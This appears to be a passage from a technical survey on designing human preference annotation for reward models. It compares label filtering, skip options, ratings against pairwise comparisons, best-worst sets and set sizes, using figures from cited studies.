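At the end of the session, annotators answered four of the six questions of the NASA Task Load Index on a seven-point scale. Niu and colleagues left out physical demand and time pressure because they considered them irrelevant. The list of 30 significantly raised mental demand compared with the list of 11, but effort and frustration did not differ significantly. For a third of the comments, however, annotators using the short list wanted a word that wasn't on it.

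The filtered list seems to combine the advantages of both. Annotators were as fast as with the short list and felt hardly more restricted than with the long one. Agreement here is the number of emotions two annotators share divided by the number that either chose, so {joy, love} and {joy, pride} score one third. The agreement figures are weaker evidence because, as Niu and colleagues point out, people with fewer options will overlap more often by chance.

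The filter also removed some answers that people would have given. Niu and colleagues found that the filtered list contained 90% of the emotions that at least two of three annotators had chosen from the full list. The third group couldn't choose the other 10%, yet they felt restricted on only 2.3 percentage points more of the comments than the group with the full list. An annotator who would have chosen "grief" from 30 options may be content with "sadness" when "grief" isn't listed.

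Some of the missing answers may have been human mistakes. Elsewhere in the study, people compared GPT-4's labels with the original human labels on texts where the two differed, and preferred GPT-4's 62% of the time. But GPT-4 also differs from people systematically. In one dataset, it labelled 260 texts as sadness that people had labelled as anger, and made the opposite switch only 27 times. A filter with this bias would push all annotators in the same direction, even if it were instructed to keep every emotion that might be present. A project can check for this by giving some annotators the full list on a random sample of items and counting how often they choose a label that the filter would have removed.

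### Letting annotators pass over hard pairs

The most direct way to make judgements easier is to leave out the hardest ones. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let the annotator do this with a "distinguishability query". The annotator sees two pairs of robot movements, says which pair is easier to compare, and then picks the better movement in that pair only.

The choice of the easier pair is itself informative. If an annotator finds A and D easier to compare than B and C, and prefers A to D, the reward model can learn that

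r_A − r_D > |r_B − r_C|

An ordinary comparison of A and D shows only that r_A is greater than r_D. The query reveals something about the strength of a preference without asking for a number. This assumes that a pair is easier because its scores are further apart. Shubatt and Yang's phone plans are a counterexample, since trade-offs made some choices harder even when the difference in value was the same. With text, annotators might also call a pair easier because it is shorter.

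Feng and colleagues expect the query to reduce cognitive load. The annotator skips the harder verdict but has to look at four items instead of two to decide which pair is easier. Whether this saves any effort depends on how long the items take to read or watch. The clear pair and the close pair in the drift-diffusion example need 7.6 and 9.9 seconds of deciding time. If each pair also takes a minute to read, two ordinary comparisons take about 138 seconds. The distinguishability query takes about 128 seconds plus the time needed to work out which pair is easier, so it saves at most 7%. If the annotator can watch each pair of clips in three seconds, the maximum saving rises to 42%. Their expectation is therefore plausible for short clips and doubtful for long responses.

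There is little evidence from people. In *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020), annotators had to say which of two images was easier to label. One found this easier than labelling the images for the first two queries but difficult for the third. Another said the choice is easy if you can read one of the two. These comments suggest that the question works well when one item is clear and badly when both are equally obscure. The lay summary of *Comparing Comparisons* presents the new queries as easier for people, but the experiments it describes are benchmarks in which robots learn to move and handle objects. Such benchmarks have a built-in reward, from which a program can compute the answers an annotator would give. Faster learning on them shows that the answers are informative but is not evidence about cognitive load.

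A simpler option is a "can't tell" button. In *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on training robots, human participants judged which of two behaviours was closer to a given target. When the behaviours were very similar, participants called about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable and got more than 80% of the others right. If they had been forced to guess on the indistinguishable pairs, their overall accuracy would have been around 62% (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50). For such pairs, the button therefore removes a lot of noise but also more than half the labels. When the behaviours differed clearly, everyone could tell them apart and all the labels were correct.

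The drawback can be larger than it looks, because developers often choose pairs for how informative they are. A common method is to train several reward models and ask people to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that the two items in such pairs often look identical to people. The team therefore let users skip difficult pairs and mixed in more pairs chosen at random.

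According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on teaching robots, a different selection rule makes the conflict less severe. The rule maximises mutual information, the amount an answer is expected to reveal about the person's preferences after accounting for noise in the answer. A question that someone would answer more or less at random scores close to zero, however much the reward models disagree about it. Questions chosen this way therefore tend to be easier to answer as well as informative.

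That reasoning works when a pair is hard because the responses barely differ, but not when the annotator lacks a fact needed to judge them, as with B and C. An annotator who can choose will compare A with D instead, and the developer gets another label indicating that a good explanation is better than an empty one. The reward model will still have to score terse true answers and fluent false ones, without any training labels that compare them.

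An experiment by Niu and colleagues shows the effect of leaving out disputed material. They started with 42,287 comments with human emotion labels and dropped those where GPT-4's labels didn't overlap with the human ones at all, which left 16,592. They then trained the language model BERT on each set and measured its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing labels. Training on the smaller set raised the score from 0.578 to 0.620 on test comments filtered in the same way, but lowered it from 0.472 to 0.442 on the full test set. The gain on undisputed comments therefore overstates the benefit for the whole range of material, though the loss on the full test set isn't clear-cut, because average recall across emotions rose on both test sets.

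A project that lets annotators skip pairs should record the skipped ones and send a sample to people with more time or relevant knowledge. If these people can't tell which response is better either, the developer can treat the pair as a tie. If they can, the skipped pairs are worth paying more to label.

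## Choosing between scores and comparisons

After making the material as easy to judge as possible, the designer next decides what to ask annotators. The two simplest formats are ratings and pairwise comparisons.

Ratings require fewer judgments than comparisons when there are many responses. Ten responses need ten ratings but form 45 pairs, although a sorting procedure can order them with about 25 comparisons if annotators make no mistakes. Ratings also show how far apart responses are. If A gets 5, B gets 4 and D gets 1, the developer learns that B is much closer to A than to D, whereas the choices "A over B" and "B over D" give only the order. Strength labels and sliders are meant to add this information to comparisons.

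The main advantage of comparisons is that annotators don't need their own scoring scale. A strict annotator may give response A a 3 and a lenient one may give it a 5, yet both can agree that A is better than response B. Comparisons also let an annotator choose between two responses that both deserve a 5.

Researchers disagree about which format is more demanding. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings as quick and simple, and comparisons as potentially demanding because the annotator has to think about two items at once. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) cites earlier work for the opposite view. Villemaud and Grossglauser co-wrote both papers. Neither paper measured cognitive load.

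### Why less information can give a better estimate

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people may make smaller errors when they judge a pair directly than when they rate each item. Ratings are certain to be at least as informative as comparisons only if people compare by privately rating both items and subtracting. In that case, a developer could get the same comparison by subtracting one rating from the other, but couldn't turn the comparison back into two ratings. A theorem called the data processing inequality confirms that the comparison would contain no more information than the ratings, because processing data can't add information to it.

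Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B, and each rating equals the true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference between two such ratings has a noise of √2 × 1.5, or 2.12. The chance that the ratings put A ahead is then

Φ(1 / 2.12) = 68%

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. If a direct comparison has a noise of 1.2, the annotator picks A with a chance of Φ(1 / 1.2), which is 80%. (This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model.) To do about as well with ratings, the developer would need three for each response, six in all. The advantage vanishes when the comparison noise reaches 2.12, the amount that private rating and subtraction would produce.

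Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, measured the errors in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. Each experiment had 100 annotators, randomly assigned to give either numbers or comparisons. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by subtracting each person's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error. The tagline and search-result tasks have no correct answers, so the error for those tasks is the share of answers on which annotators disagreed. Times are medians for the whole task.

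| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Seconds, comparisons | Seconds, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 | 181 |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distance between US cities | 17% | 20% | 84 | 144 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 | 525 |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 | 134 |
| Quality of product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 | 342 |
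| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 | 185 |

Comparisons had fewer errors than ratings in six of the seven tasks. The gap was large for circles and piano notes, which people perceive directly, and at most four points elsewhere. For taglines, the task most like preference labelling, ratings had slightly fewer errors, and disagreement was close to the 50% that coin tosses would give.

The times make comparisons look faster than they were, because the comparison version presented the same items in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, that version needed half as many answers, and a single comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a single rating. The ratios were highest for taglines and spelling, the two tasks that involved reading text.

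### How low the noise has to be

In 2014, Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparisons give better estimates of the items' quality scores. If annotators give n answers spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per score is

- for ratings: (rating noise)² × d/n
- for comparisons: c × (comparison noise)² × d/n

The factor c depends on how far apart the items are relative to the comparison noise. Both lines contain d/n, so the choice doesn't depend on the number of items or answers. Comparisons are better when c × (comparison noise)² is smaller than (rating noise)².

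Shah and colleagues could only find bounds for c, and these are too wide to use. If scores range from −1 to 1 and the comparison noise is 1, c is between about 0.00002 and 10,000. Comparisons are then certain to be the better choice only if the rating noise is above 100. A standard large-sample approximation is more helpful, and puts c at about π/4, or 0.79, when there are many items of similar quality. c grows as the items differ more in quality, because a comparison that everyone answers the same way gives little information about the size of the difference.

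With this value, the break-even point depends on what the project needs and how it counts costs:

| Goal | Held equal | Comparisons win if their noise is below | With a rating noise of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of a single pair | One comparison against two ratings | 1.41 × rating noise | 2.12 |
| Scores for many responses | Number of answers | 1.13 × rating noise | 1.69 |
| Scores for many responses | Amount of reading | 0.80 × rating noise | 1.20 |

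In the example, the comparison noise of 1.2 is low enough to favour comparisons for the first two goals, but when reading is most of the work, comparisons do only as well as ratings. An annotator has to read two responses for each comparison, so the same amount of reading allows twice as many ratings, and each rating helps to place its response against all the others.

Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in both formats first, on a few items with known answers. The two accuracy rates are enough to estimate the ratio of comparison noise to rating noise:

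√2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy of ratings) / Φ⁻¹(accuracy of comparisons)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage back into a number of standard deviations. For the 68% and 80% in the example, the formula gives √2 × 0.47 / 0.84, or about 0.8. For the tasks with correct answers in the 2015 table, it gives 0.87 for circles, 0.93 for piano notes, 1.13 for spelling, 1.20 for ages and 1.25 for distances. With the same number of answers, comparisons should therefore do better than scores on circles and notes, equally well on spelling, and worse on ages and distances, even though they produced fewer errors on individual pairs in all five tasks.

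These estimates are rough because the formula treats all pairs as equally far apart. They also leave out leniency, a rater's habit of scoring high. This habit cancels out in the subtraction when one person rates both responses, but it adds noise to the ratings when different people rate them, which makes comparisons more attractive.

Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five randomly chosen annotators per format. The average squared error was almost the same for spelling (0.36 with comparisons, 0.35 with ratings) and lower with comparisons for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51), much as the estimates would suggest. For distances, the error was much lower with comparisons (0.17 against 0.33), which contradicts the estimate. But the distance result is doubtful. The pooled ratings put only about 54% of city distances in the right order, although single annotators' ratings had ordered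 80% of consecutive distances correctly. The rating error for distances also fell from 46% to 20% between the 2014 and 2015 papers while the pooled figures stayed the same, so the pooled figures may not match the revised data.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and comparisons for responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. Thirteen annotators rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the same responses in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The preferences implied by the ratings differed from those stated in the comparisons in about 60% of pairs.

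Ties account for most of that figure. Bansal and colleagues counted every mismatch, including cases where two responses received equal ratings but one was preferred in the direct comparison. The two formats produced the same result for 40.6% of pairs. For another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and for only 14.2% did they produce opposite winners. Rounding may have created some of the ties. In a related analysis, Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result, so averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5.

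Even so, 40.6% is low, since two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of ties and winners would match 33% of the time. Much of the mismatch may come from differences between people, because separate groups used the two formats. Within the comparison format, a fourth annotator matched the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Ratings matched comparisons 63.1% of the time under the same scoring, so changing the format seems to have altered the verdicts about as much as changing the annotator did. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 63.1% comes from combined labels on both sides, which should be steadier than one person's.

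Annotators may also have weighed the merits of a response differently when rating than when comparing, but Bansal and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how. According to their abstract, people rated denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. In an example they describe, however, annotators who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the denser one marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. Pairs with opposite winners in the two formats also tended to have closer ratings than consistent pairs, as one would expect if noise were reversing close decisions.

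The format also affected the results when Bansal and colleagues evaluated the trained models. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had each pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses, the unaided model won 33.9% of the time, the one with the rating-trained reward model 39.2%, and the one with the comparison-trained reward model 45.1%. When people rated responses instead, the two reward models produced similar gains of 5 and 4.3 points. The comparison-trained model had almost twice as many labels, which might explain its lead but not why the lead disappeared when people gave ratings. A developer who tests a model in only one format may therefore draw a conclusion that the other format wouldn't support.

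In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats, which removed the difference between groups. Their 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset, with two people judging each pair. Each person rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between them or stated no preference.

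Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement for comparisons and ratings, although developers commonly assume that comparisons give more reliable labels. For preferences, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.40 when annotators compared the responses directly and 0.38 when the preferences were derived from ratings. For numerical scores, it was 0.43 for comparisons with a strength label and 0.48 for ratings. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, so either format could still be more accurate.

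When the same person judged a pair in both formats, they gave matching verdicts 60% of the time and picked opposite winners 12% of the time. Two different people using the comparison format matched 59% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure somewhat different things. That is possible, but each annotator judged a pair only once in each format, so the experiment can't separate an effect of the format from the ordinary inconsistency of someone judging the same pair twice. The items that caused strong disagreement were mostly different in the two formats, which we would expect under either explanation.

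### Personal rating thresholds

Villemaud and colleagues show that ratings can fail to distinguish two responses of similar quality, even when annotators make no mistakes and agree on the true order. In their model, every item has a quality score between 0 and 1, and each annotator gives a thumbs-up to items that score above a personal threshold and a thumbs-down to the rest. Two responses that score 0.60 and 0.62 get different ratings only from someone whose threshold lies between those numbers. If thresholds are spread evenly, that is one annotator in 50, and the developer doesn't know which one. Any annotator could order the pair with a single comparison.

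The number of annotators needed to rank n items almost perfectly from ratings grows in proportion to n², while the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to n log n. For 100 items, n² is 10,000 and n log₂ n is about 660, although the true requirements also depend on constants. A five-point scale needs a quarter as many annotators as a two-point scale, because it has four thresholds per person instead of one.

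Thresholds on a rating scale are wasted where few responses fall. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, annotators rated about 80% of responses above the middle of the seven-point scale and gave many a perfect 7, so the lower half of the scale distinguished few responses. Subtracting each annotator's average rating would correct for general leniency, but it can't separate two responses that both got a 7.

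Villemaud and colleagues designed an algorithm called threshold binary search, which keeps items in ordered groups and looks for each annotator's threshold between thumbs-down and thumbs-up. A new annotator first rates an item from the middle group. After a thumbs-up, the next item comes from a lower group, and after a thumbs-down, it comes from a higher one. Once the algorithm has found the group that contains the threshold, the annotator rates everything in it, which splits the group in two. Each annotator therefore rates few items that can't improve the ranking.

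The team tested the algorithm only in simulations without noise. With real annotators, a single mistaken rating could send the search to the wrong group. Preference projects also rarely need to rank 100 responses to one prompt, and with two to ten responses the difference between n² and n log n matters much less. Ties remain a problem even with so few responses. In Bansal and colleagues' data, 41% of pairs received equal ratings, while annotators who compared the pairs directly called 31% equal.

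### Combining ratings and comparisons

Combining ratings and comparisons in one dataset isn't enough to improve it. When Dsouza and Kovatchev merged their annotators' labels this way, overall agreement stayed practically the same. More recent methods use each format for a different part of the task.

Fageot and colleagues developed SCoRa, a model that learns one set of quality scores from both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose quality is the threshold between favourable and unfavourable ratings, and it estimates this threshold together with the scores. Because it has only one threshold, it suits ratings from one person better than ratings pooled from people with different thresholds.

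In Fageot and colleagues' basic simulation, with 100 items and equal effort assumed for ratings and comparisons, mixing the formats brought no benefit, and comparisons alone did slightly better. They then changed the goal so that errors on the best items counted far more than errors on the others. They also collected the ratings first and used them to choose which items to compare, favouring pairs with high estimated scores. The ratings ruled out the poor items with little effort before comparisons separated the good ones.

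In one version of this simulation, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. The result was similar whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget. But the budget equalled 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item, far more than any labelling project would collect. The data were all synthetic, with items in five known clusters and a few scoring much higher than the rest. Each comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings, whereas Shah and colleagues' times suggest a factor of at most 1.5.

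Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, go further and use an algorithm to choose what to ask next after each answer or batch of answers. It uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons to find the best k items in a large pool. The algorithm estimates how much quality the selection might lose by wrongly including each item currently in the top k, and by wrongly leaving out each of the others. It then chooses the question that should reduce the total expected loss most for its cost. Ratings are more useful early on, when there is little information about which items are good, and comparisons become more useful as the remaining uncertainty narrows to items near the cut-off. Close to the end of the budget, the algorithm switches to a simpler rule based only on how the next answer could improve the final selection.

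Goldberger and Rudi warn against a mistake they made at first: rewarding an algorithm for certainty about individual scores. Such an algorithm will request too many ratings, because ratings reveal the average quality of all the items, which comparisons can't do. Learning that every response is a point better than expected makes each estimate more certain but doesn't change which three are best. In simulations, the corrected method beat the few existing alternatives, but Goldberger and Rudi did not test it on real annotators either.

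Both methods suit a developer who wants to find the best few among many responses. A reward model, however, must also learn to tell mediocre responses from bad ones, and a design that stops collecting labels on everything below the top few would provide little evidence for that. With long responses, it may make more sense to ask for a comparison and then a rating of each response while both are still on the screen. Fageot and colleagues note that most of the effort of judging a long text goes into reading it, and that rating it afterwards takes little extra effort. The developer shouldn't treat these ratings as interchangeable with ratings of single responses, though. When Bansal and colleagues collected ratings for two responses shown together, the implied preferences differed from those based on separate ratings in 58% of pairs, again counting ties as mismatches.

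## Choosing how many responses to show at once

Annotators see one response at a time when they give ratings and two when they make pairwise comparisons. Many projects show four or more, so that the annotator has to read the prompt and work out what a good answer needs only once for all of them.

### What a larger set saves and costs

How much reading a larger set saves depends on the lengths of the prompt and the responses. In the chatbot data that de Langis and colleagues collected, the average item had an 84-word prompt and responses of about 136 words each. At those lengths, annotators read 356 words for a pair, 628 for a set of four (1.76 times as many), and 1,780 for five separate pairs. Longer prompts increase the saving. If annotators judge 75-word summaries of a 500-word post, a set of four takes only 1.23 times as much reading as a pair. With a one-line question such as the one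 about Spain, the prompt is so short that four responses take about twice as much reading as two.

Showing responses in sets saves much less thinking. To find the best and worst of four responses, an annotator generally needs four comparisons: A with B, C with D, then winner with winner and loser with loser. These settle five ordered pairs, only one of them without a direct comparison. A full ranking of four takes up to five comparisons and settles six pairs. For nine responses, even the most efficient procedure can take 19 comparisons to settle the 36 pairs, and few annotators will follow an efficient procedure. The remaining pairs are inferred (if A beats B and B beats D, then A beats D), so they are only as reliable as the comparisons behind them.

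The annotator also has to remember more. To compare the fourth response with the first, they have to remember the first or reread it. Rereading was already common with two responses in de Langis and colleagues' data.

A full ranking also forces the annotator to order the middle responses, even when they have no idea which is better. Suppose an annotator ranking four responses is right 75% of the time about pairs that include the top or bottom response, but only 55% of the time about the middle two. The dataset records all six pairs in the same form, so the reward model can't be trained to give the near-guess less weight than the more reliable judgements. Best-worst sets avoid this because the annotator doesn't order the middle pair.

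An annotator who misreads the prompt may mislabel every pair in the set. If a project collects pairs separately, it can give each one to a different annotator, so one person's misreading affects only one pair.

### Best-worst sets of words and faces

The main evidence for best-worst sets comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who collected sentiment scores for 3,207 English terms in two formats. About half the terms were single words, and the rest were short phrases that combined such words with a negation, a modal verb or an adverb of degree. In one format, annotators rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. In the other, they saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. They collected 20 answers per term in each format, or about 64,000 answers per format.

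Split-half reliability was 0.98 for the sets and 0.95 for the ratings. The sets reached 0.95 with only 30% as many answers. The gap was widest for awkward phrases. For the 83 positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with sets and 0.17 with ratings, while for single words it was 0.98 and 0.96. Someone who rates "nothing wrong" on its own has to decide whether it is positive or merely not negative, and three other terms on the screen may make that easier. (Both figures for these phrases are low partly because the phrases have similar scores, so small errors change their order.)

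However, this comparison holds the number of answers equal, and each answer about a set requires reading four terms. To reach a reliability of 0.95, the ratings needed ten answers per term, so annotators read each term ten times. The sets needed only three answers per term, but annotators read each term 12 times, so the ratings took slightly less reading. The difference hardly matters for single words, which take a fraction of a second to read, but it would matter a great deal for chatbot responses. For at least one quality, the pleasantness of single words, ratings also become as reliable as sets once there are about eight answers per word.

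*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton et al., 2019) found a similar advantage with photographs of faces. In two experiments, people judged about 30 faces twice, a few days apart. One group rated each face from 1 to 9, and the other picked the extremes from sets of five or six. The correlation between a person's first and second scores averaged 0.66 with sets and 0.53 with ratings for distinctiveness, and 0.76 and 0.63 for trustworthiness.

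This comparison also favours the sets, because each face appeared in five or six of them and received only one rating. A standard formula predicts how repeatable the average of k ratings will be if a single rating has a repeatability of r:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With two ratings per face, the formula gives 0.69 for distinctiveness and 0.77 for trustworthiness, slightly higher than the values for sets. It assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent, which is optimistic because people may remember their first rating. Even so, much of the advantage of sets may come from looking at each face more often. Burton and colleagues also describe sets as less cognitively demanding than ratings, but they didn't measure cognitive load. They give only one session length, about seven minutes, and don't break it down by format.

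Neither experiment compared best-worst sets with pairs. The sets did better than ratings at least partly because people didn't have to use a rating scale consistently, which is also true of pairwise comparisons. The results therefore support comparing items instead of rating them, but are little help in deciding whether to compare four items or two. The items were also words, short phrases and faces, which people can take in at a glance.

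### Best-worst sets of sentences

The drawbacks are easier to see with sentences. In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) asked four trained linguists to look for subtle bias, such as calling someone a great engineer for a woman, in messages that employees had written to praise colleagues. The linguists first marked each sentence with any of six categories of bias that applied. They then judged 107 of the sentences in best-worst sets of four, picking the most and least biased sentence in each set.

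Annotators took an average of 25 seconds to assign a category label to each sentence, and reported spending about 60 seconds on each set. For all 107 sentences, each person needed about 45 minutes for the categories and 3.5 hours for the sets, which Glenn and colleagues put at roughly 4.5 times as long. The sets took this long partly because there were about two per sentence. One set per sentence would have taken about 107 minutes, or 2.4 times as long as the categories, but the results would have been less precise. The sets took less time per sentence shown, at about 15 seconds compared with 25 for the categories.

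A second problem arises when the quality being judged is rare. In a larger collection of 4,224 sentences, annotators saw bias in only 452, or about 11%. A random set of four would contain no biased sentence 64% of the time (0.893⁴), but annotators would still have to pick the most biased one. Glenn and colleagues avoided most of the noise from such choices by first using the category labels to filter out unbiased sentences. A project looking for rare harmful responses could do the same by asking a quick yes-or-no question about every response and building sets only from those that someone flagged.

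Best-worst scores are also relative to the items in the sets. To compare sentences added later with the old ones, annotators have to judge new sets that mix the two. This is less of a problem for reward models, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, and annotators compare responses to the same prompt. But four terrible responses produce the same kind of data as four excellent ones. Burton and colleagues mention the remedy of adding a question that fixes an absolute point, such as whether the annotator would trust the person being judged enough to lend them money. For chatbot responses, the question could be whether the best one is good enough to send to a user.

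Glenn and colleagues conclude that category labels can replace best-worst sets, because the share of annotators who saw any bias in a sentence had a correlation of 0.72 with its best-worst score. This correlation is strong but leaves almost half of the variation in the rankings unexplained. With four annotators, the share can also take only a few values. A third of the sentences tied for the lowest category score, compared with 11% for the best-worst score. Category labels may be enough to find the biased sentences, but they are a poor way to rank similar ones, which is the task most like comparing good chatbot responses.

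### Set sizes in language-model training

Developers of language models have changed the number of responses they show annotators at once several times. In an early OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked annotators to rate responses from 1 to 10. Good annotators used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, the team also found it hard to detect annotators who hadn't read the responses. The team switched to showing four responses and asking for the best one, so that annotators would judge more responses for each prompt they read. This suited the summarisation task, where the source text could be 500 tokens long and a summary at most 75.

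To train a reward model on these choices, Ziegler and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula to four responses:

P(A is best) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C) + exp(r_D))

This formula also gives the amount of information in each answer. When n responses are similar in quality, the information that one choice gives the reward model about their scores is proportional to 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a set of four, so picking the best of four gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons. Picking the worst of the remaining three adds 0.67, for a total of 1.42, or 2.8 comparisons. Ordering the middle two adds another 0.5.

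| Answer | Ordered pairs it implies | Worth in separate pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 | 1 |
| Best of four | 3 | 1.5 |
| Best and worst of four | 5 | 2.8 |
| Full ranking of four | 6 | 3.8 |
| Full ranking of nine | 36 | 12.3 |

Counting the implied pairs overstates the value of a set because the pairs overlap. The figures in the last column assume that annotators choose as accurately from a set as from a pair, so they still overstate the value of sets. They also suggest that Ziegler and colleagues could have nearly doubled the information from each set, without extra reading, by also asking for the worst response.

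Showing four responses at once doesn't seem to have made people who knew the task well less consistent. Two researchers on the team picked the same summary of a Reddit post 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues showed pairs, and researchers agreed 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was therefore 48% of the way from chance to perfect agreement for the sets of four (36 of 75 points) and 46% for the pairs (23 of 50). The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different models and each agreement rate has a standard error of about four or five points.

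Paid annotators agreed with each other much more in 2020, on 72% of the pairs compared with 46% of the sets in 2019 (0.44 and 0.28 on the same measure). The 46% comes from the appendix of the 2019 paper, but the main text gives it as agreement between annotators and researchers. Stiennon and colleagues also supervised annotators more closely in 2020. They trained them to agree with the researchers, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback. Since the researchers' own consistency hardly differed between the two formats, the closer supervision is a more likely explanation for the annotators' higher agreement than the smaller sets.

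The 2019 annotators also seem to have satisficed. When comparing summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the trained model's to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. They add that each of the four summaries often had a different fault, so annotators had to weigh accuracy against coverage, grammar and repetition, which the researchers themselves found difficult to do consistently. A set of four can involve more of these trade-offs at once than a pair.

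Stiennon and colleagues don't explain why they switched to pairs, but one part of their procedure would have taken more work with more responses. Before annotators saw the original post, they wrote down what they understood each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. With four summaries, they would have had to write four interpretations per judgement instead of two.

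The InstructGPT team then had labellers rank four to nine responses at once to collect comparisons faster. For Llama 2, Meta went back to pairs and asked annotators to label how strong each preference was. None of these projects published a test of different set sizes on the same responses, so their choices are weak evidence about which size is best.

### Groups of robot clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a more demanding format did better than pairs. The interface sorts short videos of a simulated robot into groups with similar movements and displays them in a circular chart. The annotator selects two groups, removes or moves any videos that don't fit, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

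Comparing a group of five videos with a group of three gives 15 ordered pairs, but Kompatscher and colleagues' system uses only five of them, enough for every video to appear at least once. When they tried using every pair, the robot often settled on mediocre behaviour. The InstructGPT team had a similar problem when its reward model overfitted to shuffled pairs from the same ranking.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning trained a hopping robot with both interfaces, spending 21 minutes on labelling with each. They produced 86.7% more ordered pairs with the group interface, and 10.8% of those pairs were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairwise comparisons. The robot's mean reward, measured by the simulator's own scoring rule, was 1043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Groups gave the better result in seven of the ten cases. With so few participants, the difference in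 reward was not statistically significant.

The advantage seems to come from the number and choice of the pairs. In a simulation that gave every format the same number of ordered pairs, groups chosen by an algorithm did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated annotator did better, but not significantly, and that annotator chose them using the true rewards, which a real person wouldn't know.

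Participants found the pairwise interface easier to use. The participant who achieved the highest reward did so with the group interface, yet described it as more cognitively demanding. The group format therefore increased cognitive load, but it still produced more labels with slightly fewer errors.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen with long texts. Several clips can play side by side, and a viewer can see at a glance which robots have fallen over, whereas an annotator has to read responses one after another. Software can also group robot movements by joint position, so that one judgement applies to a whole group. Similar wording is a much weaker sign that two answers are equally good. If a model produced a copy of response A in which the southern half of the Earth leans towards the Sun in July, the software would probably group the two together, although one is right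 and the other wrong. Kompatscher and colleagues also doubt that their design would scale to language models, and recommend fewer than 200 clips per round.

### When a set of four is better than a pair

Whether a set pays depends on how much accuracy it costs and how much longer it takes. One way to combine the two is to measure information in bits. If an annotator judges pairs correctly with probability p, each label carries

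1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

A label carries 1 bit of information if it is always right and none if it is chosen at random. At 75% accuracy, roughly how often annotators agreed with researchers in the 2020 summarisation project, it carries 0.19 bits. Lowering accuracy by just 10 points, to 65%, reduces this to 0.07 bits, about a third as much.

Suppose annotators judge separate pairs with 75% accuracy, but the greater load of a best-worst set lowers accuracy on its five implied pairs to 65%. If the errors are independent, the five pairs together carry at most 0.33 bits, 1.75 times as much information as one separate pair. The set therefore yields less information per hour than separate pairs if it takes more than 1.75 times as long to label as one pair. If accuracy falls only to 70%, the limit is 3.1 times.

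| Accuracy of the implied pairs | Bits from five independent pairs | Longest worthwhile time, five independent pairs | Longest worthwhile time, set counted as 2.8 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.94 | 5.0 × one pair | 2.8 × one pair |
| 70% | 0.59 | 3.1 × | 1.8 × |
| 65% | 0.33 | 1.75 × | 1.0 × |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.8 × | 0.4 × |

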